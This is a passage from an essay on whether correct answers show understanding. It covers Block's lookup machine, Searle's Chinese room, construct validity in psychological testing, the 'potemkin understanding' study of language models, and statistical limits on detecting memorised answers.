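Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He thinks the example supports a version of behaviourism, and he shares Wittgenstein's view that, for the purposes of psychology, "there may be chaos inside".

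This reply works only if something is, or would be, wrong with the machine's answers. One possible fault is that a machine with a fixed list can't discuss this morning's news. Block had already answered that an intelligent person might not know the news either, like Robinson Crusoe on his island. Another is that the machine never asserts anything, since it only prints sentences that other people composed. That may well be true, but it concerns where the sentences come from, so it seems to support Block.

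One could also credit the machine with some intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests that its excellent behaviour might justify this, together with the fact that it does at least process information, however inefficiently. Block's argument has little force for someone who sincerely accepts this, because it starts from the judgment that looking up replies is not a way of thinking.

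Block considered the worry that his argument would rule out intelligence in any computer, since programmers are responsible for what every computer does. He replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, just as ours is our own although our parents did a lot to produce it. But if the looking-up machine makes a pun, some particular programmer thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation. Block also imagined a critic asking what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine. He thought this was a bit like asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. The atheist would have to admit that God existed in that case, but he needn't give up his atheism now.

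A defender can try to exclude the machine by amending the definition to require conversation of unlimited length, since the machine has a fixed limit and people seem able to go on indefinitely. But people get bored, forget things and die, so at most they could meet this requirement if they had unlimited memory and patience. Adding that condition means distinguishing the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation, and a strictly behavioural definition can't mention any of them. Daniel Dennett proposed instead that an intelligent system must produce sensible replies without an explosive growth in the searching it does. Block pointed out that this is a requirement on the mechanism, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism.

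### Searle's Chinese room

Block mentioned in passing that someone who knows only English could memorise replies in Chinese. A year earlier, John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) had built an argument around a similar case. Searle was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, receives one burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The programs could infer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers thought such a program literally understood the story.

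Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match the symbols by their shapes alone and which symbols to send back out. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he sends back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and a reader outside would find both sets of answers equally good, even though he understands only the English. He concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, since it would have nothing that he lacks.

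According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded by imagining that he memorises everything and does all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some people would insist that a separate Chinese subsystem in him does. He answered that this subsystem knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle", whereas his English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers.

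In his 1995 paper Block sided with Searle's critics. He argued that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person in it doesn't, just as Bill's company might have sold uranium to North Korea even if Bill never has. Memorising the rules makes the other parts of the system harder to see, but they are still there. Block imagined running the Chinese program as a nine-to-five job. At work you respond to everything as the program dictates, and if someone speaks to you in English, you may ask them in Chinese to speak Chinese. Then you go home and speak English as usual. If the Chinese speaker has decided to become a magician, that plan has to wait until you return to work. Block thought that two intelligent systems would share your body, and that you might be as unaware of the other's thoughts as one personality often is of another's in cases of multiple personality.

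Other critics have made a similar point. A reply to Searle in The New York Review of Books said he had misunderstood the "distinction of levels" at the heart of the systems reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an example by David Cole, who imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and thought only in Chinese. That wouldn't show that Cole himself didn't understand English. These examples show that Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the system understands it, but they don't show that it does. Block accepted that people will believe the system understands only if they already find a symbol-processing theory of the mind plausible.

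The *other minds reply* applies the argument for judging children and machines alike to Searle's Chinese room. It holds that a computer that behaves as well as a Chinese speaker deserves the same credit for understanding. Searle answers that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not what evidence we have for it. Someone who believes that correct answers are the only practical evidence of understanding could therefore accept his answer completely.

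Searle considered a robot that behaves just like a person. He agreed that we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that the robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he said that if we learned that a man inside it was matching meaningless symbols by rule, we would regard it as an ingenious dummy. He thought we credit dogs and monkeys with minds partly because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and partly because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us. He therefore treated the mechanism as evidence that can reverse a verdict based on behaviour. Anyone who accepts the systems reply, however, will say that finding the man inside is no reason to reverse it.

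### Any program, or only some programs

Searle and Block agree that good answers don't guarantee understanding, but they disagree about programs. Block rules out mechanisms that are too simple but might accept a richer program. Searle denies that running any program, however rich, could be enough by itself, so he wrote that it was "not the point at all" that different machines can produce the same answers on different formal principles. A program operates on the shapes of symbols, and he thought that shapes alone never supply a meaning. He wrote that a computer asked for 2 plus 2 will print "4" but has no idea that "4" means 4.

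Searle applied this even to a program that copied the pattern of nerve firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man could produce the same pattern by opening and closing valves on a set of water pipes, and Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese. He accepted that non-humans could understand. He regarded brains as machines, and he allowed that Martians with brains made of different stuff might have minds if they had causal powers equal to those of brains. He left it to scientists to discover what else has those powers.

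If Block is right, someone examining an arithmetic program has reason to check whether it contains a list of sums or a procedure for carrying tens, because having only a list would count against the claim that it understands addition. If Searle is right, checking would make no difference, because neither program understands addition just by running. The examiner would have to ask what the machine does besides run a program, and Searle offers no test for the causal powers he thinks understanding requires.

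### Using the mechanism as evidence

If Block's argument succeeds, the constitutive claim is false, but it doesn't follow that examiners should inspect mechanisms.

We know how Block's machine works only because he tells us. An examiner with a real machine would have to find out how it works, then decide whether its processing was rich enough. Block's machine also could not exist in practice. That matters to an examiner, though it doesn't weaken Block's case against a definition of intelligence, which needs only a logically possible counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Turing test points out that if physics rules out a table that large, passing the test might still be a reliable sign of intelligence in our world, but that physics might permit other ways of faking intelligence.

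The philosopher James Moor treats success in Turing's test as evidence of intelligence, which later discoveries could outweigh. One of his examples is the discovery that a person was secretly operating the machine by remote control. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* observes that nobody has to call Block's machine intelligent on this reading, or on any other in which a good performance doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.

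Jones's chess is a similar case, and Block had heard from a colleague that the story was true. Learning how Jones chose his moves is a good reason to stop thinking him a genius. But a suspicious spectator could have exposed him with another behavioural test, by making him play a single grandmaster with no other game to copy from.

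## The case that a test is only as good as its assumptions about who takes it

The spectator can choose a test that exposes Jones as a fraud only if she suspects that he is copying moves. Otherwise, she might watch him play ten more pairs of grandmasters and become surer each time that he is a genius.

Supporters of this case take a position between the two described so far. They agree that answers are good evidence of understanding, and often the best available, but they think nobody can tell what a set of right answers shows without knowing something about whoever gave them. Part of that knowledge is about how the test-taker arrives at answers. For instance, a teacher knows roughly how much a child can memorise and how children tend to go wrong when they carry tens.

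### What a score measures

Psychologists faced this problem when testing people long before anyone tested a language model. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the word *construct* for an attribute, such as cheerfulness or the ability to plan experiments, that psychologists suppose people have and expect to see reflected in their test performance. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct its designers want to measure.

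They gave the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.) Someone who uses the test only to predict sweating needs no further interpretation. But if she says it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead, and she needs other evidence. Her case would be stronger if high scorers also struck their fraternity brothers as tense, if painful electric shocks impaired their thinking more, and if the scores had almost no relation to students' career aims.

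Cronbach and Meehl contrasted this with *content validity*, which a test has when its questions are a proper sample of the tasks that interest the examiner. An examiner who only wants to know how many two-digit sums a program gets right can draw some at random and count the correct answers, without a theory of how the program works. She needs such a theory to claim that the program understands addition.

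Psychologists first valued the Binet scale, an early intelligence test for children, because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, according to Cronbach and Meehl, psychologists trusted the test over the teachers. If a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained about how stupid he was, psychologists would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement or held back his schoolwork. A language model that takes the same test gets a score on the same scale, but psychologists came to trust that scale through research done only on people.

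Cronbach and Meehl thought that a pattern of correlations could support an inference to psychological processes distinct from performance. The psychologist Anne Anastasi had dismissed such processes as a "will-o'-the-wisp", and Cronbach and Meehl agreed that they were elusive. They didn't share Boring's view that intelligence is, at least to begin with, whatever the tests test. But they didn't expect most constructs to be physiological, and nearly all the evidence in their examples is behaviour.

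In the 1980s Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued that every kind of validity is part of construct validity, and that testers need to validate the interpretation of a score, not the test itself. On this view, the same exam can be valid for one group and misleading for another. An exam of long word problems may measure mathematics well in native speakers, but it will partly measure reading in children still learning the language.

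### Evidence about how people reach their answers

The American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies publish *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the leading guide to testing in the United States. Sireci and Padilla list the five sources of evidence in its approach to validity: the test's content, test takers' *response processes*, the test's internal structure, the relation of its scores to other variables, and the consequences of using it.

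Response processes are the steps people take to reach their answers. If students can pass a test of mathematical reasoning by following a memorised routine, that is evidence against treating the score as a measure of reasoning, even if every answer is right.

Researchers usually collect response-process evidence by asking people to think aloud, or by recording their eye movements and how long they take. Thinking aloud is a form of behaviour, and none of these methods involves examining a brain. The evidence is also hard to interpret, and Zumbo, Maddox and Care report that assessment researchers still don't agree on what response-process data consist of. So although the 2014 edition of the *Standards* includes this kind of evidence, it gives only limited support for inspecting mechanisms directly.

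But this argument does weaken the charge of "special pleading" that Cappelen and Dever bring against people who accept a student's answers and doubt a chatbot's. Test designers ask how people reach their answers, too. They can usually stop asking once they have studied a trial group, because they expect the next student to work in much the same way.

*Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (Moore, 2022) gives an everyday example of this assumption. Alisha messages Bowen that she is unhappy, and he asks why she isn't happy. She can tell from his reply that he understood. Moore thinks she can rely on it because people assume that others represent things much as they do, and until recently they had conversed with almost nothing but other people. A program like ELIZA could send the same reply after spotting the word "unhappy". Moore concludes that tests of input and output are necessary for attributing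 understanding to a language model, but may not be sufficient.

People who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on certain others, and test designers rely on such patterns when they decide that several questions measure the same trait. *Position* (2025) argues against giving human tests to AI systems partly because these patterns can differ in language models, so a score calculated the same way may not predict the same things. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks written for language models and also found widespread gaps in construct validity.

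### Keystone sets

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) gave the middle position a mathematical form in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They started from a change in how researchers read test results. When a program classifies X-rays accurately, nobody concludes that it understands vision. But when a language model passes a school exam, many people conclude that it understands the subject, because a student would have to understand it to pass.

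Take the haiku, a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to the concept, including poems and possible definitions. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

which gives 1 to each text that it treats as valid and 0 to each that it treats as invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. The set of all interpretations that people might hold is Fₕ, and every member of it except f* is a way in which somebody might misunderstand haiku.

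A *keystone set* is a minimal set of texts such that any interpretation in Fₕ that agrees with f* on all of them must be f* itself. A person who misunderstood the concept would therefore get at least one text wrong.

Suppose only four poems exist, two about frost and two about trains, and people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three lines make a haiku.

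| Interpretation | Frost, 5-7-5 | Frost, 5-8-5 | Train, 5-7-5 | Train, 5-8-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "The pattern is 5-8-5" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Any three lines will do" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An imaginary machine | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 5-7-5 poem about frost is a poor test on its own, because someone who thinks that any three lines will do also accepts it. The 5-8-5 poem about frost is a keystone set by itself, because people with either misunderstanding accept it. Anyone who rejects it must therefore have the correct interpretation, and the examiner needn't ask about trains.

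The machine in the last row also rejects that poem, but it gets both train poems wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. Each text the machine gets wrong is a *potemkin*.

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort four poems into valid and invalid, and 15 of them are wrong. A test-taker who rejects the 5-8-5 poem about frost could be using any of eight of them, seven of which are wrong. The question works on people only because nobody uses any of those seven. If a test-taker might use any of the 16, the examiner has to ask about all four poems.

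Mancoridis and colleagues write Fₗ for the interpretations that language models might hold. Their main result is that keystone sets for people are a valid test of language models if Fₗ = Fₕ, meaning that the possible misunderstandings are the same for models and people. It would also be enough if every misunderstanding a model might have caused it to fail at least one question in the set, even if no person shared that misunderstanding. But to be sure of this, an examiner would still have to know something about how models go wrong.

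### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as a sign of understanding. They reasoned that a person who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is, and so should be able to recognise or write one. They tested seven language models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices), and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy.

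The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers gave the model three kinds of task. In *classification*, it had to decide whether an example was an instance of the concept. In *generation*, it had to write an instance that met extra conditions, such as including dialogue and the word "gravity". In *editing*, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

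| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns of figures differ for classification because a model can get half the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore doubled the error rate for that task, so that 0 means no mistakes and 1 means no better than chance. The conference version of the paper gives an overall classification rate of 0.44, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.

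In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when it had to complete a line to rhyme with "out", it chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no. In another example, it correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but couldn't give a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, which could be any length between 5 and 9.

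The results varied by subject. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when it wrote examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory. Each of these results rests on at most eleven answers. Some failures may also have had little to do with the concept. One game theory prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse). A model that understood Pareto optimality could still fail this task by repeating a number.

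### Models that mark their own answers

Mancoridis and colleagues then had nine models check their own answers. They asked each model for examples and non-examples of the same 32 concepts and, in a separate conversation, asked it whether each one was a genuine instance. A model that consistently misunderstood slant rhyme would produce bad examples and classify them as genuine. But the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, or 0.22 on the doubled scale. On that scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini scored 0.03.

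This result fits poorly with the mathematics, in which a test-taker has one interpretation that assigns one verdict to each text. A model that writes "soft" to rhyme with "out" and then denies that they rhyme doesn't seem to have a single interpretation, right or wrong.

The second procedure used questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and professional subjects. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write and answer five more on the same concept. It then marked those answers, along with versions in which it had deliberately put a subtle error. If the original answers are counted as correct and the altered ones as incorrect, its marks were wrong about 31% of the time, a figure Mancoridis and colleagues double and report as 0.62.

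In one case, a Claude model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then marked the answer wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the marking was wrong, and they take both as signs of misunderstanding. If a model gives a wrong answer and approves it, the procedure does not count the mistake. So 0.62 is a plausible minimum for mistakes, but less clearly one for misunderstandings, because an ambiguous question or a careless slip in marking would also produce a mismatch, and people who understand a subject make careless slips.

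### Would people have done better?

Mancoridis and colleagues claim that these combinations of right and wrong answers are "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, challenges this. Students often pass exams by memorising definitions and standard problems without understanding much. If a person can recite a correct definition without understanding it, the definition is not a keystone, and a model that defines a concept but misapplies it is doing what weak students do. Skemp's account of Burney's class supports this objection, since the children knew the rule for area but went wrong when one side of the field was in yards.

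The study has no human comparison group, so Mancoridis and colleagues instead present selected failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Some are convincing, like the rhyme for "out", but they don't show how many mistakes a class of students would have made on the full set. In some classification tasks, the models had to find biases in posts from the Reddit forum "Am I Overreacting", and the correct answer was the one at least two of three psychologists gave. Quite a few students might disagree with that majority.

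The post's guess is that people would do better than the models, though not perfectly. Its criticism of the doubled scores is partly mistaken, because it halves the rates for all three tasks to recover the raw errors, but only the classification rate was doubled.

Some failures may also have occurred because haiku and rhyme depend on sound, while these models were working with written text. A person born deaf might define rhyme correctly and still struggle to say which words rhyme, but few people would conclude that she had misunderstood the concept.

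Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the worry that one definition is too little evidence. In a further analysis, they required a model to define a concept and also classify up to four examples correctly before it passed. They then counted the concept as understood if the model answered ten more questions about it correctly. In the conference version, they report that this measure rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples added, which they describe as a modest gain. But ten right answers in a row is a demanding standard, which a candidate with a 91% chance of getting each question right would meet only about 40% of the time.

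### What has changed with newer models

Far more capable models have since replaced those in the study, so its figures don't show how often current models fail. Later work has mostly looked for similar gaps with different materials. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, do much better on some tasks that had exposed shallow understanding in earlier models. Their accuracy still depends on how probable the correct output is, which shouldn't matter to someone who understands the task.

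Models can still state a rule and fail to use it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) set problems in worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made five attempts each, and none of the 15 attempts passed. Typically, a model correctly named the invented law, a steady exponential decay per second, but then calculated with a formula from ordinary physics. This looks like a potemkin, but a physics student might well fall back on familiar formulas too.

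*CNeo-Bench* (2026) measured something closer to the original failure rate by counting how often a model that could explain a newly coined Chinese word failed to recover the expression it came from. One suggested cause is that training text rarely includes this exercise, even when it shows what the word means. If so, knowing something about a model's training would help an examiner decide where to look for its mistakes.

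*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes models judging definitions with an essential part removed. In 69 cases, all the models missed the problem. In one of these, interaction "between the user and the system" had become just "interaction", a change the paper concedes many people would probably miss too. In other cases, a model noticed the fault in its written reasoning but accepted the definition anyway.

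### The reply that more questions found the failures

Someone who holds that correct answers are the only practical evidence of understanding can point out that Mancoridis and colleagues never looked inside a model. They found every potemkin by asking another question and examining the answer. On this view, they showed only that asking for a definition is too short a test, and the remedy is a longer and more varied one.

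This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the study shows a need to inspect mechanisms. It is less successful on when to stop testing. In the example of the four poems, an examiner could pass a person after one answer because she knew about both of the mistakes people make. Without similar knowledge of the machine, she can rule out only the misunderstandings that would have produced a wrong answer to a question she has asked. More questions will help, but she can't tell from the number of right answers whether she has asked enough of the right kind.

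Most of this knowledge of people's mistakes also comes from marking answers, as the defender might point out. Teachers learned how children go wrong in subtraction by reading many wrong subtractions. But to apply what she learned from last year's class, a teacher has to assume that this year's children are similar. Her reasons for thinking so include their age, their schooling and their having human brains, none of which is an answer to a test question.

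The same assumption is harder to justify for language models. The nine models that marked their own examples came out within about a year of one another, yet their rates of self-contradiction ranged from 0.03 to 0.64. A list of GPT-4o's mistakes might be little help in choosing questions for o3-mini, let alone for a model trained in 2026.

The argument for treating children and machines alike needs a small but important change, because we credit children with understanding based on both their answers and what we already know about children. This is a reason to treat a machine's marks differently, and researchers can check it by comparing the mistakes that people and machines make. The reason may not be permanent. If researchers learned how a family of models tends to go wrong, they could build keystone sets for those models, and a short test would then be about as informative as it is for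 a child. They could do much of this work with behavioural tests alone, so the middle position preserves most of the defender's view, but not the idea that a right answer means the same thing whoever gives it.

Wrong answers need the same care. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) considers language models that can't produce a word from its definition but can recognise it, and can produce it after a small hint about its form. An examiner who asked only for the word would conclude that the models had never learned it.

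## Can a limited number of questions rule out memorised answers?

An examiner who suspects a program of memorising its sums can start by working out how many answers it would have to store. Two whole numbers of up to two digits make 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible sums. A lookup table of all their totals would take about 10 kilobytes, so even from a perfect score on all 10,000, she couldn't tell whether the program adds or looks the totals up.

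Giving both numbers an extra digit multiplies the number of possible addition questions by 100. The storage figures below allow a few bytes for each answer and none for the question, since an answer's position in the list can identify its question.

| What the table covers | Possible sums | Storage needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers of up to 2 digits | 10⁴ | 10 kilobytes |
| Two numbers of up to 6 digits | 10¹² | 3 terabytes |
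| Two numbers of up to 10 digits | 10²⁰ | 500 million terabytes |
| Twenty numbers of up to 10 digits | 10²⁰⁰ | More than the universe could hold |

The six-digit table would fit on an ordinary hard drive, so a machine may be answering from memory even when no child could have memorised the sums.

These tables can be cut almost in half, because 7 + 5 and 5 + 7 have the same total. They can be made much smaller still by storing only the hundred sums of two one-digit numbers, then adding longer numbers column by column from the right and carrying the tens. Schools teach this method, and it still includes a small lookup table, because most children know by heart that 7 + 8 is 15. But those hundred entries are enough to add numbers of any length, including numbers that nobody has added before.

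### A room for adding numbers

Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that he memorised all the rules of his Chinese room and still understood no Chinese. This answer is hard to judge because nobody knows what a complete set of rules for conversing in Chinese would look like. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque therefore replaced the Chinese room with a simpler one that adds up long columns of numbers. He argued, against Searle, that even this behaviour is too complex to produce without the appropriate mental qualities.

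Suppose each column contains twenty numbers of up to ten digits. A book that listed the total of every possible column would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, or more than 10¹⁸¹ if it ignored the order of the numbers. Nobody could print such a book, let alone memorise it. A book short enough to memorise would have to contain a method for working out the totals. Someone who had learned that method and could use it on any column would seem to know how to add.

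The Chinese room shows that "he memorised the book" can mean that he memorised every answer or that he memorised rules for working the answers out, which are very different achievements. If the range of questions is large enough, only the second is possible. This gives Searle no new reason to change his mind about meaning.

### How long a conversation could a machine memorise?

Block's imaginary machine stores a sensible reply to everything a judge might type in an hour, so it would need a much larger table than any of these. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) accepted that the machine is logically possible and calculated how long a conversation it could hold if it had to fit inside the universe.

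Shieber began with a deliberately generous estimate of how much information could be stored. According to physics, a bit of information probably needs a region at least about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. The part of the universe that could affect a given place has a volume below 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold at most about 10¹⁸⁴ bits. Shieber rounded this up to 10²⁰⁰.

Every additional bit of information in the judge's remarks doubles the number of conversations the machine must be ready for. A store of 10²⁰⁰ bits therefore runs out after

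log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 670 bits

of questioning. English carries only about one bit per character, because readers can often guess the next letter from the ones before it. At five bits per word, 670 bits is roughly 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. The result hardly depends on the physics. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the machine would last for about 800 words, still less than five minutes.

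Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortened the estimate further. He calculated that a store the size of the universe would last for 36.6 seconds of conversation. But a machine that large couldn't retrieve most of its replies in time, because no signal travels faster than light. Allowing for this lowered the limit to about 27 seconds, and a bigger universe would no longer raise it. A store one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

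These calculations apply to a machine prepared for *any* conversation. But a judge holds only a few, and a table covering just those would be small. Shieber therefore needed a way to generalise from the conversations a judge has held to all those she could have held.

He compared the problem to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region. If 75 of 100 darts hit red, the region probably covers well over half the board. Similarly, suppose a judge chooses k lines of questioning at random and the candidate replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. A candidate that could cope with fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning would do this well with a probability below

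e^(−k/16)

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 lines and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A table that covered half of all conversations would be no more feasible than the full one, since halving the table saves only one bit.

Shieber claimed that Block's argument fails to show that passing Turing's test is insufficient for intelligence, if we accept a minute chance of error and a very weak assumption about physics. He didn't claim to have shown that passing is sufficient, and his reply doesn't affect Block's case against *defining* intelligence by the test.

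### Catching a table with random questions

The same reasoning works for arithmetic, and with far fewer questions. Suppose a program can't add but has memorised the totals of a trillion pairs of ten-digit numbers. Its list covers one in every 100 million possible pairs. If the examiner makes up a single ten-digit sum by rolling a ten-sided die for each digit, the program will almost certainly fail. One right answer would be very strong evidence that the program isn't relying on a list of totals.

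A table that covers a fraction f of the scope will answer n random questions correctly with probability fⁿ. A table with 99% of the answers would pass a 100-question test about 37% of the time, so it could easily go undetected. But when the scope is large, nobody can build a table with even 1% of the answers.

A limited number of questions can rule out memorised answers if there are far more possible questions than the candidate could store answers to, and the examiner chooses at random from all of them. If she chooses from a published list, the candidate only has to memorise the answers to that list. Shieber pointed out that a demonstration can look convincing to an audience when the questioner has kept to topics the program handles well. Only the questioner knows whether the questions were chosen honestly, so Shieber thought a Turing test could persuade the judge but not somebody who read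 the transcript afterwards.

Choosing questions at random is easy for sums but difficult for most other subjects. Nobody has a method for generating every possible question about the French Revolution with a known probability. A history teacher writes questions that seem reasonable to her, and many of them will resemble questions that other teachers have already printed.

Random questions also don't expose a candidate that gets its answers from somebody else. Shieber likened Jones, who copied moves between two grandmasters, to an impostor in what computer scientists call a "mafia fraud". When asked to prove his identity, the impostor forwards every challenge to the person he is impersonating and sends back that person's replies. He needs to store almost nothing, so a limit on storage doesn't stop him.

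### A short procedure can be wrong

A machine that answers correctly across a very large range of questions without outside help must contain something much more compact than a list of answers. It must have compressed the answers or have a procedure for producing them, though that procedure may not be the right one.

Suppose a program adds in columns and carries the tens, but loses any carry that has passed through five columns in a row whose digits add up to 9. Given 999,999 + 1, it writes 0 in the units column and carries 1. The carry turns each of the next five nines into a 0 and is then lost, so the program answers 0.

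With two random ten-digit numbers, a carry can start in any of the five rightmost columns and still have five columns to pass through. It starts in a given column with probability 0.45, and each of the next five columns adds up to 9 with probability 0.1. The program therefore goes wrong with probability

5 × 0.45 × 0.1⁵ = 0.0000225

or about once in 44,000 sums. A test of 1,000 random sums would miss the fault 98% of the time, and a test of 10,000 would miss it 80% of the time. No one could call this program a lookup table. Yet an examiner who knew that carrying is where addition tends to go wrong might find the fault with her first question, in the way that a keystone set finds a human misunderstanding.

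### The passing grade and the cap on ridiculous answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, worked out how much an examiner can learn about a whole scope from random questions alone. They define a *domain* by four things:

- a set of questions, Q, which is the scope;
- a probability distribution over Q, which can give more weight to common or important questions;
- a set of possible answers, including "I don't know";
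- a scoring function, which gives each answer to each question a score between 0 and 1.

An answer that scores 0 is called *ridiculous*. "I don't know" may be a ridiculous answer to 1 + 1 but an excellent one to a question that no researcher has answered. The scope should include natural rephrasings of each question in it, so that a candidate can't succeed by recognising particular wording.

A system understands the domain if it meets two conditions. Its average score over the whole distribution must reach a *passing grade*, with a suggested value of 0.7, and the probability that it gives a ridiculous answer to a random question must not exceed a very low cap. A program that got 98% of its sums right but gave minus a million as the answer to the other 2% would fail the second condition.

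To choose the cap, an examiner can decide how long a test a competent candidate should survive. Suppose she wants a 95% chance of no ridiculous answers in 100 questions. Then

(1 − cap)¹⁰⁰ = 0.95

which gives a cap of about 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Leyton-Brown and Shoham decided against a cap of zero. No finite test could tell a candidate that is never ridiculous from one that almost never is, and people who understand a subject occasionally have strange lapses.

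They present this as both a definition of understanding and a way to assess it. They follow the pragmatist philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that two concepts with the same practical consequences are the same concept. By their definition, a lookup table that covered the whole scope would understand it. Block would reject that, but an examiner who shares his view could still use their method to estimate how broad a candidate's ability is.

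### What the numbers allow an examiner to conclude

The examiner draws n questions independently from the distribution and records the average score and the share of ridiculous answers. She also chooses δ, the risk of error she will accept, such as 0.05. She then calculates how far the true figures might plausibly be from the ones she observed, using the function

d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

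which measures how badly an observed rate x fits a true rate y. Her upper limit for the true rate is the largest y for which d(x, y) is no more than ln(1/δ)/n, and her lower limit is the smallest.

She concludes that the candidate understands if the lower limit for its average score reaches the passing grade and the upper limit for its ridiculous answers is within the cap. She concludes that it doesn't understand if the upper limit for its average score is below the passing grade or the lower limit for its ridiculous answers is above the cap. She uses δ/2 for each of these last two checks because either one could wrongly fail a candidate. Otherwise she draws no conclusion and needs to ask more questions.

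Leyton-Brown and Shoham prove that a verdict reached in this way is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof holds for a scope of any size, even an infinite one. It limits how often the procedure errs, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular candidate who passes understands. If an examiner tested 1,000 programs of which only ten understood, a 5% risk of error would allow up to about 50 of the others to pass.

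When the candidate has given no ridiculous answers at all, the calculation becomes simple. The upper limit is the rate y for which

(1 − y)ⁿ = 0.05

A candidate that gives ridiculous answers 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of giving none in 1,000 questions, so a clean record on that many questions can't rule out a rate of 0.3%.

| Questions asked | True average is at least (observed average 0.9) | True rate of ridiculous answers is at most (none observed) |
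|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.545 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.811 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.030% |
| 100,000 | 0.898 | 0.0030% |

The passing grade is fairly easy to check. An average of 0.9 over 100 questions is enough to show that a candidate meets a passing grade of 0.7. The cap on ridiculous answers takes many more questions to check. If the cap is 0.0005, the examiner needs almost 6,000 questions without a ridiculous answer, so 1,000 aren't enough. If the candidate gives three ridiculous answers early on, even 10,000 questions won't show that it meets the cap.

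Showing that a candidate fails takes fewer questions than showing that it passes. If 1% of its answers are ridiculous, 100 questions are too few to show that it exceeds the cap on ridiculous answers, but 1,000 are plenty.

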